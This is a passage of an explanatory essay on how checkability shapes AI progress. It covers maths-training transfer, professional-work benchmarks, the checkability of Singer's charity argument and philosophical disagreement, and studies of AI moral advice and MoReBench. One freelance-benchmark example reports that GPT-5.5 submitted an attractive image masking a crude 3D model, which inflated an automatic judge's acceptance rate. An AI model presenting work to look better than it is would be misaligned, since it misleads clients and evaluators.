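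Some failures in the open-ended project look like problems with managing a long task, and a missing check can't explain them. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which a program could have caught instantly. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent even though they could see the balance at any time.

The AI reviews are harder to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable reviewer could be used to train better research agents. But their AI reviewers mostly saw bad papers and mostly rejected them, so nobody knows whether they would recognise a good one. The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

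A fairer test would use the same question in both conditions. Researchers could score the question about changing data by, for example, how often a detector is right on hidden datasets. They could give that score to half of the agents and withhold it from the rest, keeping the software, budget and graders the same for all.

### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

If models learn general reasoning from checkable problems, fields without automatic checks should benefit too. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) notes that learning mathematics seems to improve people's general reasoning, which is one reason to hope it does the same for AI.

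In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer. Another learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, filtered to those with the right final answer. They tested both copies on three groups of four tests.

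| Average score (%) | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for the middle score in the reinforcement learning column, but their four separate results average 51.0.)

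Both copies benefited from the same answer key, yet imitation badly damaged performance on the easier tasks, so checked answers alone don't guarantee that a skill will carry over. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal workings and word choice much less than imitation did, which may be why it did less harm. Among more than 20 models from other developers, those trained by reinforcement learning also tended to carry their gains over better.

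The gains outside mathematics were uneven. The model's score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, but its average on the other reasoning tests rose only from 36.6% to 46.2%. Its score on a test of following instructions barely changed, from 69.2% to 70.0%. On a test of questions within a conversation, it started at 10%, so part of its improvement to 28.2% may have come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

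These tests all have an answer key or a scoring program. The study is therefore good evidence that mathematical training helps with other checkable tasks, but it provides little evidence about whether such training helps with legal advice or moral argument. OpenAI's prose Olympiad proofs may be an example of skill spreading beyond automatically checkable tasks, but the company hasn't disclosed how it trained the model that wrote them.

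### Progress in professional work

Professional work has no general automatic verifier, but experts can compare two pieces of it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and journalism. A task took a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

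Models have improved quickly on this test. GPT-4o's work was at least as good as the professional's in 12.4% of comparisons and GPT-5's in 38.8%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. The best model at the test's launch, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for that later model, though this is the company's own figure.

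How that pace compares with mathematics depends on the measure. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the GDPval score rose by 1.9 points, from 83.0%, while the score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose by 8.3 points, from 27.1%. The gain in mathematics was about four times as large in points, but the failure rate fell by about 11% on both tests. The share of GDPval comparisons that the model lost fell from 17.0% to 15.1%, and the share of mathematics problems it failed fell from 72.9% to 64.6%.

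High scores on GDPval don't mean that a model could do the job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the instructions supply everything relevant, whereas office workers have to find out what a client wants and search through old files. Brand and Burnham expect such tests to track how useful AI is as an assistant.

Appearance can also sway judges. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 beat professionals on only 14% of plain-text tasks, compared with 48% of slide presentations. The article suggests that neat formatting may have impressed the graders. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations. Either way, the early results for writing were much weaker than the headline score.

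AI agents succeed less often on freelance projects, but their success rate has risen similarly fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test built from real commissions in fields such as architecture, animation and product design, in which human judges decide whether a client would accept the work. The best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months. Better software and larger budgets for the agents probably contributed to the increase.

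An automatic judge would have overstated this progress. The Center for AI Safety tuned one to match human verdicts on older models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the model supposedly shown in the picture was a crude, untextured shape.

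People seem to agree more about law and finance than about ethics, but less than about mathematics. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* grades each answer in law and finance against 10 to 30 criteria, and two experts agreed on 79.6% of the verdicts. GPT-5 Pro, the best model tested, scored 0.37 out of 1 on the harder legal questions and 0.39 on the harder financial ones. These results are from 2025 and don't show how scores have changed over time.

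### What a pass mark hides

The same work can look half finished or worthless depending on the pass mark. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* describes a test in which bankers wrote about 150 criteria for each task. GPT-5.4 met slightly more than half of the criteria. Bankers would have accepted 16% of its outputs as a useful starting point, but only 2% met every critical criterion and none were ready to send to a client. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports another test of office work, in which Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. However, at least one model met half or more of the criteria on 60 of the 91 tasks.

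The zeros in GDPx may include similar partial successes. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* notes that some of its fields use pass-or-fail grading and others a continuous score. Under pass-or-fail grading, a model that gets nine tenths of a contract review right scores the same as one that does none of it.

The researcher mentioned earlier, who gave 12 models the same reproduction task, showed how long this can go on. The task was to rebuild a 2018 experiment in which a small neural network identifies a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Two programs take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each plans its moves by searching through possible continuations of the game. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met.

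The number of requirements that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. But almost every attempt at the whole experiment failed until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear all at once when judged only by whether the experiment worked. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier but not train it properly on a few pixels. Later, o1 built the search and the debate correctly in one of three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 came closer, with mistakes as small as a missing minus sign, which made the two opponents cooperate. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded.

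Small gains on each part multiply, as in the ten-step task described earlier. A model that meets each of the 14 requirements independently 70% of the time meets all of them in fewer than 1 attempt in 100. At 99%, it meets all of them in about 87 attempts in 100. When only meeting every requirement counts as success, steady improvement on each one looks like years of failure followed by sudden success.

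This was one programming task with 14 requirements written by one person, and newer models may have seen code for such an old experiment. The task also turned out to be quite checkable. The result shows that pass-or-fail grading can hide gains, but it doesn't show that hidden gains exist in fields where nobody could write such requirements.

### How much of the gap comes from checking?

The best evidence that checking matters comes from experiments that change only the verdicts. Lv and colleagues' model, for example, learned a lot from correct verdicts and nothing when half of them were wrong. Neither data nor money can explain that difference. But this experiment was within mathematics, so it doesn't by itself show that checking explains why mathematics is ahead of other fields.

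Checking is probably the main cause of the gap between mathematics and philosophy. Neither field needs experiments or earns much revenue. Mathematics has had more agreed answers and more investment, but largely because people can tell when a mathematical answer is right.

The case that checking explains the gap is weaker for law, finance and other professional work. Models have improved rapidly there on tests in which experts compare finished documents, and part of the apparent gap comes from strict pass marks. Much of the rest seems to involve finding information in thousands of files, operating unfamiliar software and keeping to a plan for days. Better checks might help models learn those skills, but agents also struggle with long tasks when the rules are as easy to check as a page limit.

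No study supports putting a percentage on how much of the gap checking explains. Easy checking attracts investment and generates training data, so an estimate that treated those effects as competing explanations would understate the importance of checking.

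## What can be checked in a moral argument, and what cannot?

A moral argument usually combines logic and facts with claims about what people ought to do. Anyone can check the logic and the facts much as in other fields. The claims about what people ought to do are harder to check, and a famous argument about giving to charity shows to what extent this is possible.

### The child in the pond

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into refugees. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries had a duty to help them. He compared the situation to walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would mean muddy clothes, but that hardly matters next to the child's death. The argument runs as follows:

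1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
2. If people can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, they ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving away money that they would otherwise spend on things of no moral significance.
4. So they ought to give that money away.

If Singer is right, buying new clothes just to look well dressed is wrong when the money could have kept someone from starving. Most people see nothing wrong with buying the clothes and regard a gift to famine relief as generous. Singer also prefers a stronger version of step 2, under which people may decline to help only if they would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. They should then keep giving until another gift would cause them as much suffering as it relieved.

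People still argue about Singer's pond example. According to The Tablet's *Should you save a child in danger?* (2026), Singer gets so many questions about it that he compares the people asking to Rolling Stones fans demanding "Satisfaction" at every concert.

### Checking the logic

Step 4 follows from the first three. Let *R*(*x*) mean that *x* is something very bad that a person can prevent at no morally significant cost, and let *O*(*x*) mean that the person ought to prevent it. If *f* is the suffering caused by famine, the core of the argument is:

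for every *x*, if *R*(*x*) then *O*(*x*)
*R*(*f*)
therefore *O*(*f*)

A proof assistant such as Lean would accept this immediately.

Logic can also expose a bad moral argument without settling any moral question. Singer considers someone who reasons that if everyone in his position gave £5, the refugees would have all they needed, so he has no duty to give more than £5. The premise shows only that he would have no duty to give more if everyone else did give £5. They don't, so his conclusion doesn't follow.

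As with a theorem, the formal statement may not capture what the words meant. Step 2 doesn't specify whether "anything morally significant" refers to each gift or to the total. A gift of £5 is trivial for most people in rich countries, and so is the next one, but a thousand of them cost £5,000. If the test applies to each gift separately, people have to keep giving until the next £5 would itself be a real loss. If it applies to the total, they can stop much sooner. Utilitarianism.net's *Study Guide* to the article lists "repeatability" as a common objection. Lean would accept a valid argument for either amount.

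### Checking the facts

Keeping the refugees alive for a year would have cost an estimated £464 million, or about £52 each, and the world had given about £65 million. An accountant could check such figures. One of Singer's comparisons is slightly off, though the mistake doesn't affect his moral argument. He writes that Britain valued the Concorde airliner more than thirty times as highly as the refugees' lives, but the amounts he gives, £440 million and £14.75 million, have a ratio just below thirty.

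It is harder to check whether aid works in the long run. Some critics said that famine relief only postpones starvation if the population keeps growing. Singer replied that this would be a reason to pay for population control instead of food, not a reason to keep the money. In a later postscript, he saw a serious case for refusing aid to countries that did nothing to slow population growth. He kept the same principle, but his beliefs about the facts changed what he thought it required.

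Researchers can update such facts. *Ethics and Absolute Poverty* (Boesch, 2021) restates Singer's case with newer figures, including the deaths of more than 5 million children from preventable and treatable diseases in 2019. People may disagree about how much good a particular programme does, but they broadly agree on what evidence would answer the question.

Some objections that sound moral are partly factual. Singer discusses the worry that if a moral code is too demanding, people will abandon all of it, including its ban on murder. He calls where to draw the line a very difficult empirical question. A psychologist could at least test whether people who hear a demanding version of morality give less than people who hear a mild one.

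### Testing the moral premise

No experiment shows whether step 2 is true. Philosophers test such a principle by working out what it implies in particular cases and comparing those implications with their other moral judgements. The pond is one such case. When Singer asks students in his ethics course what they should do, they predictably say they should save the child, and that ruining their shoes is no reason not to.

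But many principles give the right result in the pond case. One person might believe in a duty to rescue anyone when it takes little sacrifice, another in a duty to rescue people nearby, and a third in a duty to help in sudden emergencies but not with lasting poverty. All three would save the child, just as many different programs can pass the same test.

Philosophers try to separate the principles by changing the case. Singer asks whether you would be less obliged to save the child if other people were standing around the pond doing nothing. If you wouldn't be, the mere presence of others who could help doesn't remove a duty. He also argues that distance cannot matter in itself to anyone who accepts that morality is impartial.

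A programmer normally decides what the correct outputs are before running the tests. In ethics, when an argument conflicts with a common judgement, people can reject either one. Singer relies on the common judgement that we must save the drowning child, but he rejects the common judgement that luxuries are harmless and doesn't count it as evidence against his argument. A critic can instead trust the judgement about luxuries and conclude that Singer's principle must be too strong.

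Two imaginary readers, Ruth and Omar, show how this can happen without a logical mistake. Both start out 90% confident in Singer's principle and 95% confident that it applies to their own spending, but only 20% confident that they ought to give the money away. These figures are inconsistent, because a conclusion that follows from two premises with probabilities *p* and *q* must have a probability of at least *p* + *q* − 1, which here is 85%.

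Ruth raises her confidence in the conclusion to 85% and starts giving. Omar can't believe that buying a coat is wrong, so he lowers his confidence in the principle to 25%. His minimum confidence in the conclusion is then 0.25 + 0.95 − 1, or 20%, which is the confidence he started with. Both now have consistent beliefs and agree about all the facts. They could tell from the argument that they had to change at least one belief, but not which one.

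Omar still thinks he should save the drowning child, so he needs another principle to explain why. He might choose a duty to help in emergencies he comes across in person. Ruth can then ask about a child he sees drowning on a live video feed and could save by pressing a button. He can extend his principle to cover that case, or accept that he would have no duty to press the button.

Singer had a similar exchange with the philosopher John Arthur. Singer had left readers to decide what was morally significant, expecting them to agree that fashionable clothes were not. In his postscript he grants that people could disagree "without being obviously irrational", and that the weaker principle makes it too easy to avoid giving. He relies instead on the stronger version, which he thinks is defensible because moral judgements have to be impartial. Arthur thinks people may give extra weight to their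 own interests simply because they are their own. The disagreement is now about impartiality, which is another moral premise.

The behaviour of people who accept such arguments doesn't show whether the arguments are correct. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The ethicists expressed somewhat stricter views about charitable donation but did not behave significantly better on any of the eight issues in the study. Singer points out that people often fail to do what they ought to do, so their behaviour is no evidence against the duty.

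### Reflective equilibrium

Ruth and Omar are both using a method that the philosopher John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgements about cases and looks for principles that explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, then checks the result against further cases. They reach an equilibrium when their principles and judgements fit each other and they find no reason to change either.

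Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes how philosophers weigh intuitions against principles. (Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) Philosophers give their intuitions a lot of weight, but not unlimited weight. They also value principles that are simple or appealing in themselves. Someone who always thought eating meat was fine may decide it is wrong because they can't find an acceptable principle that permits it.

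People can use this method carefully and still reach different conclusions, because they start with different judgements and differ in how readily they give them up. Someone who values simplicity will accept a few strange verdicts to keep a short principle, while someone else will add an exception for each. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practices to a case such as using pigs in medical experiments. Even people who start with the same values might refine them differently.

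Scientists also adjust theories and observations to fit each other, and sometimes throw out a measurement that conflicts with a good theory. But if the theory is wrong, other laboratories keep getting the same measurement, even when their researchers would prefer a different result. A moral judgement may also persist, but only because people still find it convincing. A person with consistent prejudices could therefore be in reflective equilibrium too.

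Proofs can sometimes show exactly where principles conflict. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen published a proof that two principles most people like can conflict. The first is that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. The second is that each person should have the final say over some purely personal matter, such as what they read.

Suppose there is one copy of a scandalous book. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have his lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Whether the prude reads it is his own business, so nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it. Whether the neighbour reads it is the neighbour's business, so the neighbour reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to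 the neighbour reading it. Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others, so no ranking can both respect each man's choice about his own reading and follow the preference they share.

The proof takes a minute to check, and a computer could check it too. It shows that the two principles can't both hold without exceptions. To choose which of them to weaken, we use reflective equilibrium again.

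### Why later agreement is not an answer key

Perhaps later agreement could settle a moral argument that experiments can't. If nearly everyone accepts Singer's conclusion by 2100, it might seem reasonable to mark Ruth right and Omar wrong.

Carlsmith argues that testing a moral argument by whether people later agree with it would be different from scoring a forecast. Nobody can grade a forecast about 2050 today, but people can grade short-range or old forecasts to see which methods work. The outcome also doesn't depend on what forecasters believe. In ethics, people can learn how opinion changes and where a consensus forms, but this doesn't show whether the consensus is right. Agreement with Singer in 2100 might come from good arguments, but it might also come from rising incomes that had made giving painless, or from a very effective advertising campaign.

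Agreement can be good evidence. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. Researchers can find out which case applies to weather forecasters or doctors by comparing their past answers with what happened, but to do the same for moral judgements they would first need to know the right answers. Philosophers also read the same books and train in the same departments, so their opinions are far from independent.

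### How much do philosophers agree?

Even without such a key, lasting agreement would suggest that moral arguments were making progress. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers argues that philosophers have reached far less agreement on true answers to their field's big questions than scientists and mathematicians have on theirs. The big questions in philosophy include whether we have free will and what the basic principles of morality are. Chalmers doesn't claim that philosophy makes no progress.

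The philosopher David Chalmers compares two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 for the new century. When Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems. The comparison is a little unfair, since Hilbert chose his problems partly because mathematicians had a chance of solving them, but the contrast is still large.

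Chalmers traces the difference to premises that opponents can deny without giving up much. A mathematician who rejects an axiom to avoid a theorem gives up a great deal, and so does a physicist who rejects a well-replicated observation. A philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually find a premise to reject, as Omar did, and remain respectable. Arguments therefore tend to produce what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement", in which a theory's defenders replace its crude versions with ones that avoid the objections but rarely abandon the theory itself.

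Surveys give a rough measure of the disagreement. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed. One question was about three families of moral theory. Consequentialists judge actions by their results. Deontologists believe in duties or rights that hold even when breaking them would produce better results. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. The table gives the share of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

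| Question | Most common answer | Other listed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first three months | Permissible, 81.7% | Impermissible, 13.1% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75.1% | Permissible, 17.7% |
| Divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five | Divert, 63.4% | Don't divert, 13.3% |
| Push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five | Don't push, 56.0% | Push, 22.0% |
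| Eating animals and animal products | Both permissible, 48.0% | Only animal products, 26.5%; neither, 18.4% |
| Moral theory | Virtue ethics, 37.0% | Deontology, 32.1%; consequentialism, 30.6% |

Respondents could choose more than one moral theory, but 25.0% chose only virtue ethics, 21.4% only consequentialism and 19.7% only deontology. Two respondents picked at random would have about a 15% chance of having chosen the same single theory and about a 68% chance of agreeing about abortion.

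Philosophers therefore agree more about some practical questions than about the theories meant to explain the answers. This is encouraging for anyone who only wants practical answers, since people with different theories can still reach the same verdict. But the agreement may also reflect a shared background, because most respondents worked in English-speaking countries. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey. Those who did still disagreed about some practical questions, such as eating animals.

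Philosophers don't seem to change their minds much. Among those who answered the survey in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points relative to the alternatives. These are net changes, so people who moved in opposite directions would cancel out. Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing the table's figures directly with those from 2009, because the 2020 survey covered a much broader group.

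Progress is easier to find on smaller questions, especially when philosophers rule something out. Chalmers's standard example is the rejection of the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a justified true belief about the time, but doesn't seem to know it. Chalmers cites this rejection as a case of large agreement, but 23.6% of respondents to the 2020 question accepted or leaned towards the definition, so the result is less settled than a mathematical theorem.

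*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that professional philosophers have published more and more over the long term but have so far not converged on answers to the big questions.

It is less clear what an individual should conclude from this. *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement* (Coliva, 2024) discusses the view that people should suspend a belief when someone equally competent disagrees. If that is right, Ruth and Omar should both be less confident. But 70.2% of the survey's respondents thought two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Chalmers likewise thinks an individual may know something their peers deny, though a community that remains seriously divided can't claim to know it collectively.

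### Do moral questions have answers?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, and 62.1% of the survey's respondents accepted or leaned towards that view, compared with 26.1% for anti-realism. If the anti-realists are right, philosophers may fail to agree because there is no independent truth for them to find. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view of ethics, but he notes that it doesn't explain why philosophers also disagree about moral realism itself. If the realists are right, Ruth or Omar may be mistaken, but neither can prove it to the other. On both views, people can still be wrong about the facts or contradict themselves. Carlsmith adds that people might care about their own way of reasoning because it is theirs, even if no way is objectively correct.

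### Is philosophy exceptional?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks people understand the methods of philosophy much less well than those of mathematics and science. Mathematicians can describe a valid proof in terms of logic and set theory. For science, Dai points to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program of *n* bits gets a weight of 2^−*n*, so simpler explanations count for more. No computer could carry this out exactly. Dai admits that both accounts are far from perfect, but nobody has a similar account of how philosophy works.

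Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is a science, though like mathematics it is not a natural science. The post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* summarises his view. He thinks philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that theoretical physics might have more in common with analytic philosophy than with experimental physics. In his view, thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, add to philosophical knowledge bit by bit. When someone proposes a deep difference between philosophy and the sciences, Williamson typically replies that it misdescribes philosophy, misdescribes the sciences, or is minor.

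The post concludes that if AI systems can do the work of the other sciences, they should be able to do philosophy too. Its writer nevertheless thinks Dai is more likely to be right, though without much confidence. One reader objected that physicists and mathematicians can define their terms and start working, while philosophers also have to ask how people form concepts. The writer replied that every science depends on concepts that might be misleading, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

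Another reply is that philosophy consists of the questions left over after other fields separated from it. Physics, psychology and logic were once parts of philosophy, and became separate once people had reliable ways to study them. The remaining questions are therefore bound to look harder. Chalmers agrees that this is part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why these particular questions have gone unanswered for so long. Separation also didn't always produce answers, since psychology has not settled how the mind relates to the body.

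Mathematicians checked each other's proofs for more than two thousand years before anyone wrote down modern logic, and scientists ran good experiments long before Solomonoff induction, so a formal account of a method can't be what makes people agree. Chalmers's explanation is that these fields had premises or observations that almost nobody would deny. Williamson may still be right that philosophers reason much as other researchers do, because the same reasoning produces less agreement when its starting points are in dispute.

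Dai's point applies more strongly to machines. A person can recognise a good proof without a theory of proof, but a proof assistant needs explicit rules. Philosophers can't write a comparable program for judging moral arguments until they can describe what makes one good beyond its logic and facts.

### Debate as a game

Some people compare philosophy to chess, where confirming the best move is about as hard as finding it. A philosophical argument might count as successful if every objection to it has a reply that can itself be defended against every further objection. If so, checking an argument would be no easier than finding one.

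If every claim has ten possible objections and every objection has ten possible answers, three rounds produce a million possible debates. A defender who already has one good answer to each objection needs to defend only 1,000 of them, which is still a large number. Critics of the comparison reply that people wouldn't learn much from an argument whose only support is a search through every objection. Useful knowledge usually comes with a general reason, and a single good counterexample can make thousands of lines of debate irrelevant.

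Comparing philosophy to chess makes philosophy look too easy in one respect. A chess game ends in a position that both players can recognise as checkmate or a draw, and a computer can work backwards from there. When Omar denies that he has a duty to press the button, Ruth thinks she has refuted him, while he thinks he has only accepted a slightly implausible conclusion. No rule determines who has won, so even a computer that had searched every line of their debate could not score the final positions.

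## What has AI contributed to ethics so far?

No program can score an AI system's moral answers, so researchers have mostly asked people how good the answers seem, and models do well by that measure. Some philosophers also find models very useful in their own work, especially for the mathematical parts. A larger contribution would be a moral result that philosophers accept and build on, as mathematicians have begun to do with AI proofs.

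### Moral advice that people like

MedEthEx, an early attempt to automate moral expertise, copied the judgement of one medical ethicist. She considered cases such as a patient refusing treatment, rated how strongly four duties, including justice and respect for autonomy, bore on each possible response, and chose the response she thought right. The program then looked for a rule that would explain all her choices. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could predict what its trainer would say.

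Language models learn from the writing of a huge number of people, and some researchers compare them with average opinion. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues had two OpenAI models, both now old, predict how people would judge 60 situations, then collected ratings from 940 people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the predictions correlated highly with the human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. This is possible because correlation measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If every prediction were two points above the human rating, the correlation would be perfect but every prediction would be wrong. The models tended to rate good actions as better than people did and bad ones as worse.

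Agreement with average opinion doesn't make a judgement correct. In other studies, people rate how good the answers are. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by people. The reply *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* notes that university undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and attributes the higher ratings to GPT-4's style.

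Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. They had 900 people rate both sets of advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters considered GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and saw no significant difference in nuance. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the advantage as slight. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of the advantage.

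Some of the columns may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style, and in late 2023 they asked three groups to judge advice from both without knowing who had written it. Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale. The ratings showed no clear difference, and ruled out an advantage for Appiah of more than about a quarter of a point. Others saw both pieces of advice and picked the more useful one.

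| Group | People recruited | Choices in favour of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 100 | 59.6% |
| Academics and clergy | 18 | 55.5% |
| MBA students | 69 | 51.3% |

Only the online participants' preference was statistically significant. The academics and clergy are the most interesting group because they might notice a subtle flaw that other readers would miss. But only 11 of them made these choices, so their result is compatible with a true preference for GPT-4 anywhere from roughly 34% to 75%.

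Meincke and colleagues then tested whether people would accept such advice. Of those who had seen only the dilemmas, 72.6% said they would rather hear from a human expert. Among people who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred Appiah's when the sources were labelled, compared with 46.3% when they were not. The advice was the same, so a preference can depend on who people think wrote it. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) found something similar. Its 230 participants liked the models' moral judgements better overall but were less likely to agree with a judgement if they believed a machine had written it.

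The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to using such ratings at all. He told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*) that it was "wrongheaded" to trust the average verdict of casual online raters over Appiah's, since they might reject an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time. Christian Terwiesch, who worked on the GPT-4 study, admits that good advice is hard to separate from persuasive writing. The ratings are reasonable evidence that readers find the advice useful, but "more morally correct" in Dillion's study means only that the advice seemed more correct to the raters.

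### Grading the reasoning

Researchers can grade a model's reasoning instead of its conclusion. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,000 moral dilemmas. In one, someone must decide whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In another, an AI research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. The 53 experts produced 23,018 criteria in all. Each criterion has a weight between +3 (critically important) and −3 (critically harmful). A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and one that does the reverse scores 0.

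Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models, mainly on the reasoning they wrote before their final answers.

| Aspect of the reasoning | Criteria satisfied, average of 14 models |
|---|---|
| Avoids illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |
| Sets out its reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Identifies the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Helps the person decide what to do | 50.1% |
| Weighs the considerations against each other logically | 47.9% |

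(The running text of the study gives lower averages, such as 41.5% for logic, but the 14 separate results average the figures above.)

Scores on mathematics and coding tests did not predict scores on MoReBench. The correlations with four other benchmarks were between −0.245 and 0.216. This is only weak evidence that skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to ethics, because with 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true one from about −0.36 to 0.67. Smaller models also often beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because the smaller models wrote out more of their reasoning and so had more chances to meet a criterion. For models such as GPT-5, the researchers could usually see only a summary of the reasoning, which makes comparisons between companies unreliable.

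Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that MoReBench made the models look worse than they are, because the experts had listed what a good answer should cover, while the models had to write the answer itself. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write such lists for 100 dilemmas, the lists by three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the experts had listed.

They also found many of the experts' criteria too specific. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, but GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria in the public half of the benchmark broke this rule. After GPT-5.4 rewrote those criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

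The rewritten test may be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on it, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. A test on which such different models nearly tie can't show whether the best ones have become better at ethics. In the list-writing task, the old and small Mistral 7B covered 85.7% of the experts' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar suggest that even small models learn enough moral knowledge in early training to do well.

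Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' lists contained more than twice as many unique points as the experts'. Most of the surplus was advice about how to reason, such as framing the dilemma fairly or admitting uncertainty. The models and experts contributed similar numbers of unique points about consequences, duties, rights and the obligations of particular roles (1,448 and 1,330, respectively).

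Nobody yet knows how good human answers would compare with the models'. Zhu and Lazar say that without such a comparison, a score of 60% could be above or below human level. Chiu and colleagues had experts write answers to 30 of the dilemmas, and the good ones averaged 0.53. However, their printed formula gives scores from −1 to 1, while they describe the scale as 0 to 100, so it is unclear how 0.53 relates to the models' scores.

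The same experiment shows that the benchmark can't measure whether a conclusion is right. A second group of experts wrote good answers that argued for the opposite conclusions, which averaged 0.55, not significantly different from 0.53. Chiu and colleagues wanted this result, because they designed the benchmark not to favour either side. But it means a model could reach the wrong conclusion on every dilemma and still get a high score, provided it reasoned carefully.

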